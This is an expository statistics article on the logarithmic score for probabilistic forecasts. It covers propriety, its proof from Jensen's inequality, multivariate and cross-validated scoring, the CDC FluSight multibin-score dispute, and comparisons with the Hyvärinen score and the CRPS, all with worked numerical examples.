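# The logarithmic score for predictive densities: propriety, spatial dependence and Bayes factors

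## What does the logarithmic score measure?

The logarithmic score measures how well a probabilistic forecast fitted what happened. A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes instead of naming one. The score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It is one of many scoring rules, which are functions that take a forecast and an outcome and return a number. Forecasters use these scores to rank competing forecasts, and statisticians use them to compare models. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a standard review, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) name weather and climate prediction, finance and macroeconomics as fields where probabilistic forecasting was already routine.

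### Predictive densities and the definition

Tomorrow's noon temperature can take any value on a continuous scale, so the probability of any one exact value is zero. A forecast of such a quantity therefore takes the form of a predictive density: a curve p(y) over the possible values y of something not yet observed, with a total area of one beneath it. The area under the curve between 22 and 24 degrees is the probability that the temperature falls in that range. Once the temperature is known, the logarithmic score (log score) is

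log p(y),

the natural logarithm of the height of the curve at the observed value. Higher is better.

Many forecasts come from a statistical model whose parameters the modeller has had to estimate, and the predictive density should carry that uncertainty as well. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, a set of lecture notes from Edinburgh, writes the density as an average over the parameters θ:

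f(y) = ∫ f(y | θ) f(θ) dθ.

Suppose that temperatures scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and that the modeller estimates the mean as 20 degrees with a standard error of 1. If both distributions are normal, the variances add to 4 + 1 = 5, and the predictive density is normal with a standard deviation of about 2.24 instead of 2.

Now take two forecasts for the same noon, in degrees Celsius. The narrow forecast is N(20, 2²), a normal density with mean 20 and standard deviation 2. The wide forecast is N(21, 4²). For a normal density with mean m and standard deviation σ, the log score is

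log p(y) = −0.919 − log σ − (y − m)²/(2σ²).

The constant is half the logarithm of 2π. The term −log σ lowers the score of a wide forecast whatever the outcome, and the last term lowers the score according to how far the outcome is from the forecast mean, measured in the forecast's standard deviations. The temperature turns out to be 23. The narrow forecast scores −0.919 − 0.693 − 1.125 = −2.74, and the wide one scores −0.919 − 1.386 − 0.125 = −2.43. The wide forecast scores higher by 0.31, which is the logarithm of 1.36, the ratio of its density at 23 (0.088) to the narrow forecast's (0.065).

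Other temperatures would have given other results:

| Observed temperature | Narrow forecast, N(20, 2²) | Wide forecast, N(21, 4²) | Wide minus narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | −1.61 | −2.34 | −0.72 |
| 23 °C | −2.74 | −2.43 | +0.31 |
| 28 °C | −9.61 | −3.84 | +5.78 |

The narrow forecast has the higher score for any temperature between about 16.9 and 22.5 degrees. Its advantage there is never large, but its loss at 28 degrees is severe because the score depends on the squared error.

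### Why one score means little by itself

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A density can exceed 1 because it is probability per unit of the scale, and a forecast that concentrates its probability in a small part of the scale must have a high density there for the total area to be one. For example, a normal forecast for the temperature of a laboratory water bath, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, has a peak density of 3.99 and can score as high as +1.38. A positive log score therefore does not indicate an error or an especially good forecast.

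Much of a score reflects how predictable the quantity was. A normal forecast with standard deviation σ that exactly matches the distribution of outcomes has an average score of −1.42 − log σ. That is −1.42 for a tropical island where temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and −3.03 for an inland station where the standard deviation is 5 degrees. The difference of 1.61 has nothing to do with the forecasters' skill. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Lindgren recommends comparing models by the difference in their scores for each outcome, because the scores of several models at one data point depend on each other. An outcome that is hard to predict tends to lower all of them.

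The score also depends on the units. In Fahrenheit the same two forecasts become N(68, 3.6²) and N(69.8, 7.2²), and the observation becomes 73.4. Each curve is 1.8 times as wide, so its height is divided by 1.8, and both scores fall by log 1.8 = 0.59, to −3.32 and −3.02. The difference is still 0.31. Any smooth one-to-one change of scale, even one that stretches the scale unevenly, leaves the difference unchanged if it is applied to both forecasts. For example, a hydrologist who forecasts the logarithm of rainfall instead of rainfall itself multiplies the density at an observed 50 mm by 50, which adds log 50 = 3.91 to the score. If two competing forecasters both make this change, the difference between their scores stays the same, but if only one does, that forecaster gains 3.91 without having made a better forecast.

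A forecaster can also inflate the score when data look continuous but are discrete. Suppose a station reports only whole degrees, and a forecaster who knows this concentrates the probability for each whole degree in a band a thousandth of a degree wide around it. The narrow forecast gives a probability of 0.066 to the interval from 22.5 to 23.5. Concentrating that probability in the band around 23 produces a density of about 66 and raises the score at 23 from −2.74 to +4.18, although the forecaster knows no more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a prediction contest, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge of April 2005. The problem disappears if the forecast assigns probabilities to the values that can occur and the score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the observed value.

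### Good's proposal and the later names

Gneiting and Raftery credit the logarithmic score to I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which Good first gave as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in 1951. The paper deals with the relationship between the theory of probability and the theory of rational behaviour. In it, Good suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates, and mentioned a connection with information theory. Gneiting and Raftery also trace the general idea of propriety to this paper. Under a proper score, a forecaster expects to score best by stating an honest belief.

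One reason to use a logarithm is that it turns the product of independent events' probabilities into a sum. Suppose a consultant gives probability 0.8 to each of three independent events, and so 0.512 to all three occurring. If they all occur, the joint forecast has a log score of −0.67, which is also the total of the three separate scores of −0.223. A client who paid by log score would therefore pay the same for one joint forecast as for three separate ones.

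The score has since acquired several names. Gneiting and Raftery list "predictive deviance", from a 2001 paper by Knorr-Held and Rainer, and "ignorance score", from a 2002 paper by Roulston and Smith. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, gives "negative log probability loss" and "log loss" for forecasts of a yes-or-no event. *Scoring rules*, a page on the forum LessWrong, adds "surprisal" and notes that every score on the forecasting platform Metaculus is a type of log score.

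Most of these names refer to the score with the opposite sign, −log p(y), for which lower is better. Lindgren also uses this sign. In statistics, "deviance" usually includes a factor of −2 rather than −1.

The negative log-likelihood has the same formula as the logarithmic score but is used differently. To fit a model, a statistician holds the data fixed and varies the parameters to minimize −log p(data), as Lindgren's code does. In scoring, the forecast is fixed before the outcome is observed.

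### Surprise, in nats and bits

The negative of the log score can be read as the forecaster's surprise at the outcome. The surprise is zero if an event given probability 1 happens, and it grows without limit as the probability given to the event approaches zero. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with logarithms to base 2. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability or density, and one bit to a factor of 2, so one bit is 0.693 nats and one nat is 1.443 bits. For example, if a forecaster gives heads a probability of one half and the coin lands heads, the surprise is one bit.

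For a continuous quantity, the probability of a reading depends on its precision. If the thermometer reads to a tenth of a degree, the probability of reading 23.0 is roughly the density at 23 multiplied by 0.1. This is 0.0065 under the narrow forecast and 0.0088 under the wide one, so the surprise is 5.04 nats (7.27 bits) under the narrow forecast and 4.73 nats (6.83 bits) under the wide one. The surprise under the narrow forecast is a little more than that of seven heads in a row from a fair coin. A finer thermometer would raise both surprises by the same amount, so the difference between them would still be 0.31 nats (0.44 bits).

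A forecast can be correct and still leave some surprise. Giving each face of a fair die a probability of one sixth results in 1.79 nats of surprise at every throw, and no other forecast has a lower average.

### Several quantities at once

A forecast may concern more than one quantity, say the noon temperatures y₁ and y₂ in two neighbouring towns. The joint density p(y₁, y₂) describes both together: it is a surface over all pairs of values, with a total volume of one. The marginal density p(y₁) describes the first town alone, and comes from the joint density by integrating over every possible value of y₂. The conditional density p(y₂ | y₁) describes the second town once the first temperature is known. The vertical bar means "given", as in the notation of Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*. The definition of the conditional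 density ties the three together:

p(y₂ | y₁) = p(y₁, y₂) / p(y₁).

Suppose the forecast for each town's temperature is N(20, 2²), with a correlation of 0.8 between the two towns. The temperature in the first town is 23, which scores −2.74 under its marginal density. This makes a warm day more likely in the second town, where the conditional density is normal with mean 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4 and standard deviation 2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.2. The temperature there is 22, which scores −1.16 under this conditional density. The logarithm of the joint density at (23, 22) is the sum of the two scores, −3.89.

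The order in which we score the towns doesn't change the total. If we start with the second town, its marginal score at 22 is −2.11. The conditional density for the first town is then N(21.6, 1.2²), its score at 23 is −1.78, and the total is again −3.89.

Repeating the step for a third quantity, a fourth and so on gives the chain rule for n quantities:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

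The log score of a joint forecast is the sum of the log scores of its one-step forecasts, each of which predicts one value given all the earlier ones. Gneiting and Raftery credit A. P. Dawid with showing in 1984 that the density a model gives to a whole series of data can be read in this way. Marginal densities can replace the conditional densities only when the quantities are independent.

The shift from a change of units also grows with the number of quantities forecast. A joint density for two temperatures is probability per square degree, so going from Celsius to Fahrenheit lowers its logarithm by 2 × 0.59 nats. For 100 temperatures, the logarithm falls by 59 nats. The difference in logarithmic score between two joint forecasts of the same quantities does not change.

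### Held-out data and cross-validation

All of this assumes that the forecast was made before the outcome was known. A model scored on the same data it was fitted to has already adapted to the chance features of that sample, so its score overstates how well it predicts new data. The usual remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and score it on the rest.

Lindgren gives an example with simulated data, in which the mean of y falls and its variance rises as a second variable x increases. Lindgren fitted three models to 20 observations and then scored them, along with the true model, on those 20 and on 2,000 new ones. The notes report a related score which, for normal predictions, is a simple rescaling of the log score. Converted, the averages per observation are as follows:

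| Model | 20 observations used for fitting | 2,000 new observations |
|---|---|---|
| True model, true parameters | −1.42 | −1.46 |
| Changing mean and variance, fitted | −1.39 | −1.67 |
| Changing mean, constant variance, fitted | −1.51 | −3.33 |
| Constant mean and variance, fitted | −1.53 | −4.09 |

On the data used for fitting, the best fitted model scored better than the true density, which no forecast can be expected to do on new data. On the new observations it scored 0.21 nats worse than the true density. The two models with constant variance scored only slightly worse than the others on the original 20 points but far worse on the new ones. About half of the new observations lay outside the range of x used for fitting, so the test also involved extrapolation.

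Holding data out is wasteful when data are few. Cross-validation repeats the split so that every observation is predicted. In ten-fold cross-validation, the modeller divides the data into ten parts, fits the model to nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. Leave-one-out cross-validation does the same with single observations. The modeller must choose how much to leave out, and different choices give different scores.

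Gneiting and Raftery propose predicting each observation from a random subset of the others, with the subset's size equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. The proposal follows from the chain rule. If the data have no natural order, one can shuffle them and apply the rule to the shuffled list, in which any given observation is equally likely to have any number of the others ahead of it. Averaged over all shuffles, the sum of these cross-validated log scores is exactly the logarithm of the joint density of the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation keeps only the final step of each shuffle, where the last observation is predicted from all the others, so it can rank two models differently than their joint densities do.

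## Why does the logarithmic score reward honest forecasts?

A forecaster does not know the outcome when choosing a forecast, but can work out what each possible forecast would score on average. Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome follows the density q but states the density p. The expected log score is then

S(p, q) = ∫ q(y) log p(y) dy,

where the belief q supplies the weights and the stated density p supplies the scores. For outcomes in separate categories, a sum replaces the integral. A score is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, so that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if every forecast other than q has a lower expected score.

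Some scores are proper but not strictly proper, which means that an honest forecast gets the best expected score but some dishonest forecasts do equally well. One example is a score of 1 if the category given the highest probability occurs and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 can state 0.99 and expect the same score, because rain is the most probable category either way.

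In their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) name Brier (1950) as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956.

### The proof from Jensen's inequality

The expected loss from stating p while believing q is the difference between the two expected scores:

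S(q, q) − S(p, q) = ∫ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] dy.

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and p. The log score is strictly proper if the divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = q, assuming the honest forecast has a finite expected score.

The proof rests on the shape of the logarithm, whose graph bends downward everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log X for a positive random quantity X is at most the logarithm of the average of X, and the two are equal only if X does not vary. Let X be the ratio p(Y)/q(Y) of the stated density to the believed density at the outcome Y, where Y follows q. The average of this ratio is

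∫ q(y) [p(y)/q(y)] dy = ∫ p(y) dy,

taken over the values that the forecaster believes possible. This is at most 1, because p is a density. The average of log X is therefore at most log 1 = 0. But the average of log X is S(p, q) − S(q, q), so stating p cannot raise the expected score.

The loss is zero only if the ratio is constant and its average is 1. Then p(y) = q(y) everywhere, except perhaps at isolated points that have no probability.

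The same algebra holds if q is the actual distribution of the outcomes instead of someone's belief. The divergence is then the difference between the best possible expected score and the forecast's expected score, so the model with the smallest divergence has the highest expected score.

### Two cases in numbers

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.7. If they state 0.7, their expected score is 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = −0.611. If they state 0.9, it is 0.7 log 0.9 + 0.3 log 0.1 = −0.765, which is 0.154 nats lower. The ratio in the proof is 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 if the event happens and 0.1/0.3 = 0.333 if it does not. Its average is 1, but the average of its logarithm is −0.154.

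The divergence is not symmetric. A forecaster who believes 0.9 and states 0.7 loses only 0.116 nats.

For a continuous quantity, suppose the forecaster believes in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and states a normal density with the right mean but a standard deviation of rσ. The squared error averages σ², so the last term of the normal log score averages −1/(2r²) instead of −1/2, while the term for the width changes by −log r. The expected loss is

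log r + 1/(2r²) − 1/2.

| Stated standard deviation ÷ believed one (r) | Expected loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 |
| 1.1 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.65 |

A forecaster who states half the true standard deviation loses two and a half times as much as one who states double. When r, the ratio of the stated to the true standard deviation, is near 1, the loss is roughly (r − 1)², so a forecaster who is 10% off in either direction loses about 0.01 nats per forecast.

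### Convex functions and entropy

The 0.7 example also has a geometric reading, which leads to a general theorem. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and states it. For the log score and a yes-or-no event,

G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

G is the negative of Shannon entropy, which is the average surprise that remains when the forecast is correct. Plotted against p, G is a convex curve that is lowest in the middle and rises to zero at both ends.

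If the stated probability is fixed at 0.9 and the belief q varies, the expected score, q log 0.9 + (1 − q) log 0.1, is a straight line in q. The line touches the curve of expected scores for honest forecasts at q = 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else. At q = 0.7 the curve is at −0.611 and the line is at −0.765. The gap between them, 0.154, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

For forecasts of categories, a score is regular if it is finite, except that it may be minus infinity when something happens to which the forecast gave probability zero. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a regular score is proper if and only if the expected score of honest forecasts is a convex function G and the scores for each stated forecast come from a tangent to G at that forecast. It is strictly proper if and only if G is also strictly convex, with no straight stretches. The tangents to a convex curve never rise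 above it, so no dishonest forecast can have a higher expected score than the honest one. Conversely, if honest forecasts always have the highest expected score, then G is at every point the maximum of a family of straight lines, and such a maximum is always convex.

For several categories with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, the score when category i occurs is

S(p, i) = G(p) − Σⱼ pⱼ Gⱼ′(p) + Gᵢ′(p),

where Gⱼ′ is the slope of G with respect to pⱼ. Negative Shannon entropy is G(p) = Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, with slopes Gⱼ′ = log pⱼ + 1. The weighted sum of the slopes is G(p) + 1, because the probabilities add to one. Substituting gives G(p) − G(p) − 1 + log pᵢ + 1 = log pᵢ, the log score. Other convex functions yield other proper scores, among them the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

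### Why the density itself will not do

The linear score, which scores a forecast by p(y) without the logarithm, is improper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 0.7, but 0.7 from reporting that the event is certain. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the best report under the linear score is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the forecaster's probability is below or above one half.

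Gneiting and Raftery give a counterexample for densities. A forecaster who believes the outcome has a standard normal distribution, and reports that distribution, has an expected linear score of 1/(2√π) = 0.282. If the forecaster instead reports a uniform density between −ε and ε, the expected score is the average height of the normal curve over that interval. The curve is higher than 0.282 wherever y is within √(log 2) = 0.83 of zero, so any uniform density with ε below 0.83 scores higher than the honest forecast. With ε = 0.5 the expected score is 0.383, although the forecaster believes the outcome has a 62% chance of falling outside the interval. Under the log score, the same report has an expected score of minus infinity.

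Some improper scores are easy to repair. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes a general method. The evaluator finds the report that would maximize the expected score if the stated forecast were true, and scores that report instead. The method fails for the linear score because a narrower density around the peak of the stated forecast always does better, so no best report exists. It fails for the same reason for the "probability score" that Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed for weather forecasts in 1999. That score is the total forecast probability in a window around the observation.

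Improper scores can also reward too much spread. Brehmer and Gneiting discuss the squared error divided by the forecast variance, which is the last term of the normal log score apart from a factor of one half. This score lacks the −log σ term that penalizes width, so a forecaster can always improve the expected score by stating a larger variance.

### Weights and skill scores

A proper score can become improper when an evaluator adjusts it. Suppose an evaluator emphasizes heat waves by multiplying each log score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. Brehmer and Gneiting note that a forecaster who believes the density q then does best by reporting the density proportional to w(y)q(y). If the evaluator counts only days above 30 degrees, the forecaster does best by placing all the probability above 30 degrees every day.

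Skill scores can introduce such weights through division. A skill score expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

skill = (S_forecast − S_reference) / (S_perfect − S_reference).

The reference is often climatology, the long-run frequency of the event. For a yes-or-no event, a perfect forecast has a log score of zero, so the skill of a single forecast is 1 − log p / log r, where p and r are the probabilities that the forecaster and the reference gave to what happened. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%. The reference scores −1.609 if it rains and −0.223 if it does not, so dividing by these scores gives the forecaster's log score about seven times as much weight on a dry day as on a wet one. The honest forecast of 50% has an expected skill of −0.77. Expected skill is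 highest, at +0.05, if the forecaster reports a 12% chance of rain.

The distortion shrinks if the evaluator divides total scores instead of individual ones. Allan Murphy found that, for the Brier score, computing skill forecast by forecast can encourage considerable hedging, that is, stating something other than one's belief to raise the expected score. Computing skill for a whole collection of forecasts generally encourages only a little hedging, and is approximately strictly proper for 100 or more forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson add that the skill score stays proper if the reference score is a constant calculated from separate data. If the evaluator takes the climatological frequency from the same sample as the forecasts, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample.

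For predictive densities, the log score does not allow a skill score. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that S_perfect does not exist, because a perfect forecast would have to be infinitely high at the outcome. Subtracting the reference's log score without dividing still rewards honest forecasts. The reference's score depends on the outcome but not on the forecaster's report, so subtracting it shifts the expected score of every possible report by the same amount.

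### The FluSight dispute

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the FluSight influenza forecasting contests since the 2013/14 season. For several years it scored them with the multibin log score, an improper variant of the log score. Teams gave probabilities for the week in which the season would start or peak, and for the percentage of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide. The multibin log score is the logarithm of the total probability in the correct bin and its d neighbours on either side. *Forecast Evaluation*, an early CDC statement of the rule with d = 1, gives the example of a forecast with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for weeks 44, 45 and 46. If the season starts in week 45, the forecast scores log 0.6 = −0.51, whereas the ordinary log score would be log 0.3 = −1.20.

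The organizers later used d = 5 for the percentages and d = 1 for the weeks. Nicholas Reich and colleagues acknowledged that the score was improper, but argued that it measured accuracy that matters in practice, since a forecast that misses the peak by a week may be as useful as an exact one. Johannes Bracher then criticized the score in a 2019 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

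Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, explains the incentive. Take a forecast and blur it, by spreading the probability of each bin equally over that bin and its d neighbours on either side. The multibin score of the original forecast equals the ordinary log score of the blurred one, plus the constant log(2d + 1). Because the ordinary log score is proper, a forecaster wants the blurred forecast to match the belief as closely as possible, and must therefore submit something sharper. Bracher works out four examples for the peak week:

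| Belief | Best report | Expected score, honest | Expected score, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3–5: 1/3 each | Week 4: 1 | −0.270 | 0 |
| Weeks 2–6: 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | Weeks 3–5: 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| Weeks 2–6: 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Weeks 3 and 5: 1/2 each | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| Weeks 2–6: 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 | Weeks 3 and 5: 0.91, 0.09 | −0.417 | −0.256 |

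In the third example, the best report gives no probability to week 4, which the forecaster thinks the most likely.

Bracher also applied the strategy to the national forecasts that a successful Los Alamos team had submitted in 2016/17. The average score improved for all seven targets, by between 0.03 nats for the peak intensity and 0.11 nats for the one-week-ahead percentage. Some of the altered forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health department. Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but warned that teams could do so unintentionally by tuning their models to it through cross-validation. At least one team avoided this by using the ordinary single-bin score to choose the weights in its combined forecast, as Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) report in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with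 iterative one-week-ahead distributions*.

Reich and colleagues replied in PNAS, discussing how useful different scores are in public health. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* reports that the exchange led CDC to change its scoring from the 2019/20 season. The new rule was the single-bin log score with a floor of −10 (*Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*). Bracher and Reich co-wrote *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021), which grants that the multibin score is easier for practitioners to interpret and notes that the floor also breaks propriety.

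The floor of −10 weakens the incentive for honesty far less. Suppose a team believes that 100 unlikely bins have a probability of 0.0001 each. If it reports zero for each of them and scales up the other probabilities, it scores −10 instead of −9.21 when the outcome falls in one of those bins, and slightly more than an honest forecast would in every other case. Its expected score rises by 0.002 nats.

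FluSight has covered hospital admissions since 2021/22. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates those seasons with the weighted interval score, a proper score for forecasts stated as prediction intervals. CDC divides this score by that of a baseline model (*FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*). Like a skill score, the ratio should give forecasters little reason to hedge as long as each score is averaged over many forecasts.

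### Honesty pays only in expectation

Propriety concerns the average score over outcomes, so a dishonest forecast can score better on a single outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 but states 0.9 scores −0.105 instead of −0.357 if the event happens. Over ten independent events that each have probability 0.7, the exaggerated forecasts have a better total score if at least nine events happen, which has probability 0.15. Over 100 events, the probability that exaggeration gives the better total is below 0.01. The number of observations needed to separate two forecasts depends on how much their score differences vary, which propriety does not determine.

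A proper score may not reward honesty in a contest where only the leaders win prizes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) observes that truthful reporting maximizes a forecaster's expected payment when the payment is a proper score, but that most real contests rank the forecasters and reward only those at the top. If every rival honestly states 0.7 for a single event, a competitor who states 0.9 wins outright with probability 0.7. The score itself can also depend on rivals' forecasts, as in the gambling score examined in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021). With three or more forecasters, this score is improper and favours forecasts that depart from the average of the others. The log score avoids this problem because it depends only on the forecaster's own forecast and the observation.

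Even a forecaster paid by log score may not want to maximize the average score. Stating a probability of 0.5 guarantees a score of −0.693, whereas an honest 0.7 results in either −0.357 or −1.204. Someone who dislikes risk may accept a lower average for less variation. For example, if a forecaster's satisfaction with a score s is −e^(−s), which falls ever more steeply as the score drops, then a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.60.

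Propriety also doesn't make the forecaster's belief accurate. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9, and reports it, expects an average score of −0.325. If such events happen only 70% of the time, the actual average will be −0.765, the same as for a forecaster who believed 0.7 but reported 0.9.

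## How does it differ from other proper scores, and what does that cost?

Every strictly convex function of the forecast yields a strictly proper score, so the log score is one of many. It differs from nearly all the others in being local, meaning that it depends on the predictive density only through the density's value at the observed outcome.

Suppose three types of weather are possible, and two forecasters both give probability 0.5 to the type that occurs. One splits the remaining probability equally between the other two types, and the other puts all of it on one of them. Both have a log score of −0.693. Their Brier scores, summed over the three types, are −0.375 and −0.5, because the Brier score also depends on how a forecast spreads probability over the types that did not occur.

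### Bernardo's theorem

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, was concerned with the design of experiments by scientists who cannot say what their results will be worth. The paper's lasting result for forecasting is that, under regularity conditions, every proper local score has the form

a log p(y) + f(y),

where a is a constant that is not negative and f depends only on the outcome. The constant sets the unit, and f(y) adds the same amount to every competitor's score, so neither changes a ranking. Unless a is zero, the score is the log score in all but name.

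For categories, the argument needs only a Lagrange multiplier. Let sᵢ(pᵢ) be the score when category i occurs. A forecaster who believes the probabilities q chooses p to maximize Σ qᵢ sᵢ(pᵢ), subject to the probabilities in p adding to one. At the best report, a small increase in any pᵢ must raise the expected score at the same rate λ, the multiplier. Otherwise the forecaster could gain by moving probability from one category to another. Propriety requires the honest report p = q to meet this condition, so

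qᵢ sᵢ′(qᵢ) = λ for every i.

So far λ could depend on q. But with at least three categories, we can hold q₁ at 0.2 and move probability between the second and third. Nothing changes for the first category, so λ stays the same, and q₂ s₂′(q₂) must have the same value for every q₂ between 0 and 0.8. Repeating this with other categories and starting values shows that q s′(q) equals a single constant a everywhere. The slope of the score is then a/q, and integrating it gives a log q plus a constant for each category.

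The argument fails for a yes-or-no event because fixing one probability also fixes the other. The only requirement left is that q s₁′(q) = (1 − q) s₂′(1 − q), which many functions satisfy. For the Brier score, written as −(1 − q)² for the category that occurs, both sides equal 2q(1 − q). *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) therefore limits its uniqueness result for the log score to cases with more than two outcomes.

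### Scores that also use the slope of the density

A looser definition of locality admits more scores. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, let the score depend on the density at the outcome and on a finite number of its derivatives there. They found new proper scores for every even order of derivative and none for any odd order. The simplest is the Hyvärinen score, which is

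H(p, y) = −2 (log p)″(y) − [(log p)′(y)]²

when higher is better. For a normal forecast it equals 2/σ² − (y − m)²/σ⁴. If the temperature is 23 degrees, the forecast N(20, 2²) scores −0.06 and N(21, 4²) scores 0.11. These numbers are in units of one over squared degrees, and they have no interpretation as surprise.

The main attraction of the Hyvärinen score is that, unlike the log score, it does not require the normalizing constant. Many models specify only the shape g(y) of a density p(y) = g(y)/Z, where Z is the total area under g and may be very hard to compute. Since log p(y) = log g(y) − log Z, and log Z does not vary with y, log Z disappears when we differentiate with respect to y.

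Parry and colleagues give an example in which readings follow N(θ, 1) but each reading y enters the data only with a known probability k(y). The normalizing constant is then a complicated function of θ, so maximum likelihood usually has no explicit solution. Maximizing the total Hyvärinen score gives a simple estimate of θ, the average of y − κ′(y), where κ = log k. If larger readings are more likely to enter the data, κ′ is positive and subtracting it corrects the average downwards.

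The same cancellation can hide a serious error. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, consider densities with one peak on each side of zero that fall to zero in between. If the right-hand peak has total probability α, then log p(y) on that side is log α plus a fixed function. α therefore disappears just as Z does, and the Hyvärinen score is the same whether the forecast gives the right-hand peak a probability of 1% or 99%. Their main theorem covers only densities that are positive everywhere. Even with such densities, if the density between two peaks is very low, only the rare outcomes there reveal that the peaks have the wrong probabilities.

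### Credit for near misses

Bernardo defended locality as a principle, writing that in judging a scientist's conclusions we should count "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and point out that atmospheric scientists, including Epstein in 1969 and Staël von Holstein in 1970, had already proposed scores that give credit for probability placed close to the outcome. An admiring online essay on the theorem, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, grants that locality is harder to motivate than propriety.

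The best-known score that gives credit for near misses is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). According to Waghmare and Ziegel, it is the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued quantities. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, then

CRPS(F, y) = −∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Each threshold x defines a yes-or-no event, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all of them. An equivalent formula is

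CRPS(F, y) = ½ E|X − X′| − E|X − y|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The first compensates for the forecast's own spread, and without it a forecaster would do best by naming a single value. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value it is minus the absolute error. At 23 degrees it is −1.99 for N(20, 2²) and −1.33 for N(21, 4²), the same order as under the log score.

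Now suppose a cold front may or may not arrive before noon. The forecast gives half its probability to N(10, 1²) and half to N(20, 1²). If the temperature is 10 degrees, the log score is −1.61. If it is 15, midway between the peaks, the log score is −13.42, because the forecast density there is close to zero. The CRPS is −2.62 at 10 degrees and −2.22 at 15. The CRPS is highest at the median of the forecast, even if there is almost no probability there.

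Forecasters compete on the same outcome, so this does not yet show that the CRPS misranks forecasts. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, therefore compares two forecasts with the same two-peaked shape but different centres. In our example, the rival forecast would have peaks at 15 and 25. If the temperature is 15, the rival's density there is about 134,000 times as high as the original forecast's. Its log score is better by 11.8 nats, but its CRPS is worse, at −2.62 against −2.22. Du sees this as a reason to include the log score in every evaluation.

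The CRPS can be defended here. The rival gave half its probability to temperatures around 25, ten degrees too warm, so its average distance from the outcome was 5.4 degrees, compared with 5 for the other forecast. For a user whose losses rise steadily with the size of the error, the rival was slightly worse. Gneiting and Raftery consider sensitivity to distance particularly desirable for forecasts with several peaks, the same case that Du uses to argue against the CRPS.

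Because the log score is local, it also can't distinguish between two forecasts that both give the observed value zero density, even if one is much closer. Suppose one forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 21 and 22 degrees, another does so between 41 and 42, and the temperature is 20. Both log scores are minus infinity, while the CRPS is −1.33 for the first and −21.33 for the second.

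A score based on distance depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one rainfall forecast is concentrated tightly around 30 mm, another is concentrated tightly around 75 mm, and 50 mm falls. Their CRPS values are close to −20 and −25, so the lower forecast scores better. If both forecasts are stated for the logarithm of rainfall instead, the values are close to −0.51 and −0.41, and the higher forecast scores better. Du shows that such reversals can also happen with the other common proper scores, whereas the difference in log score between two forecasts never changes.

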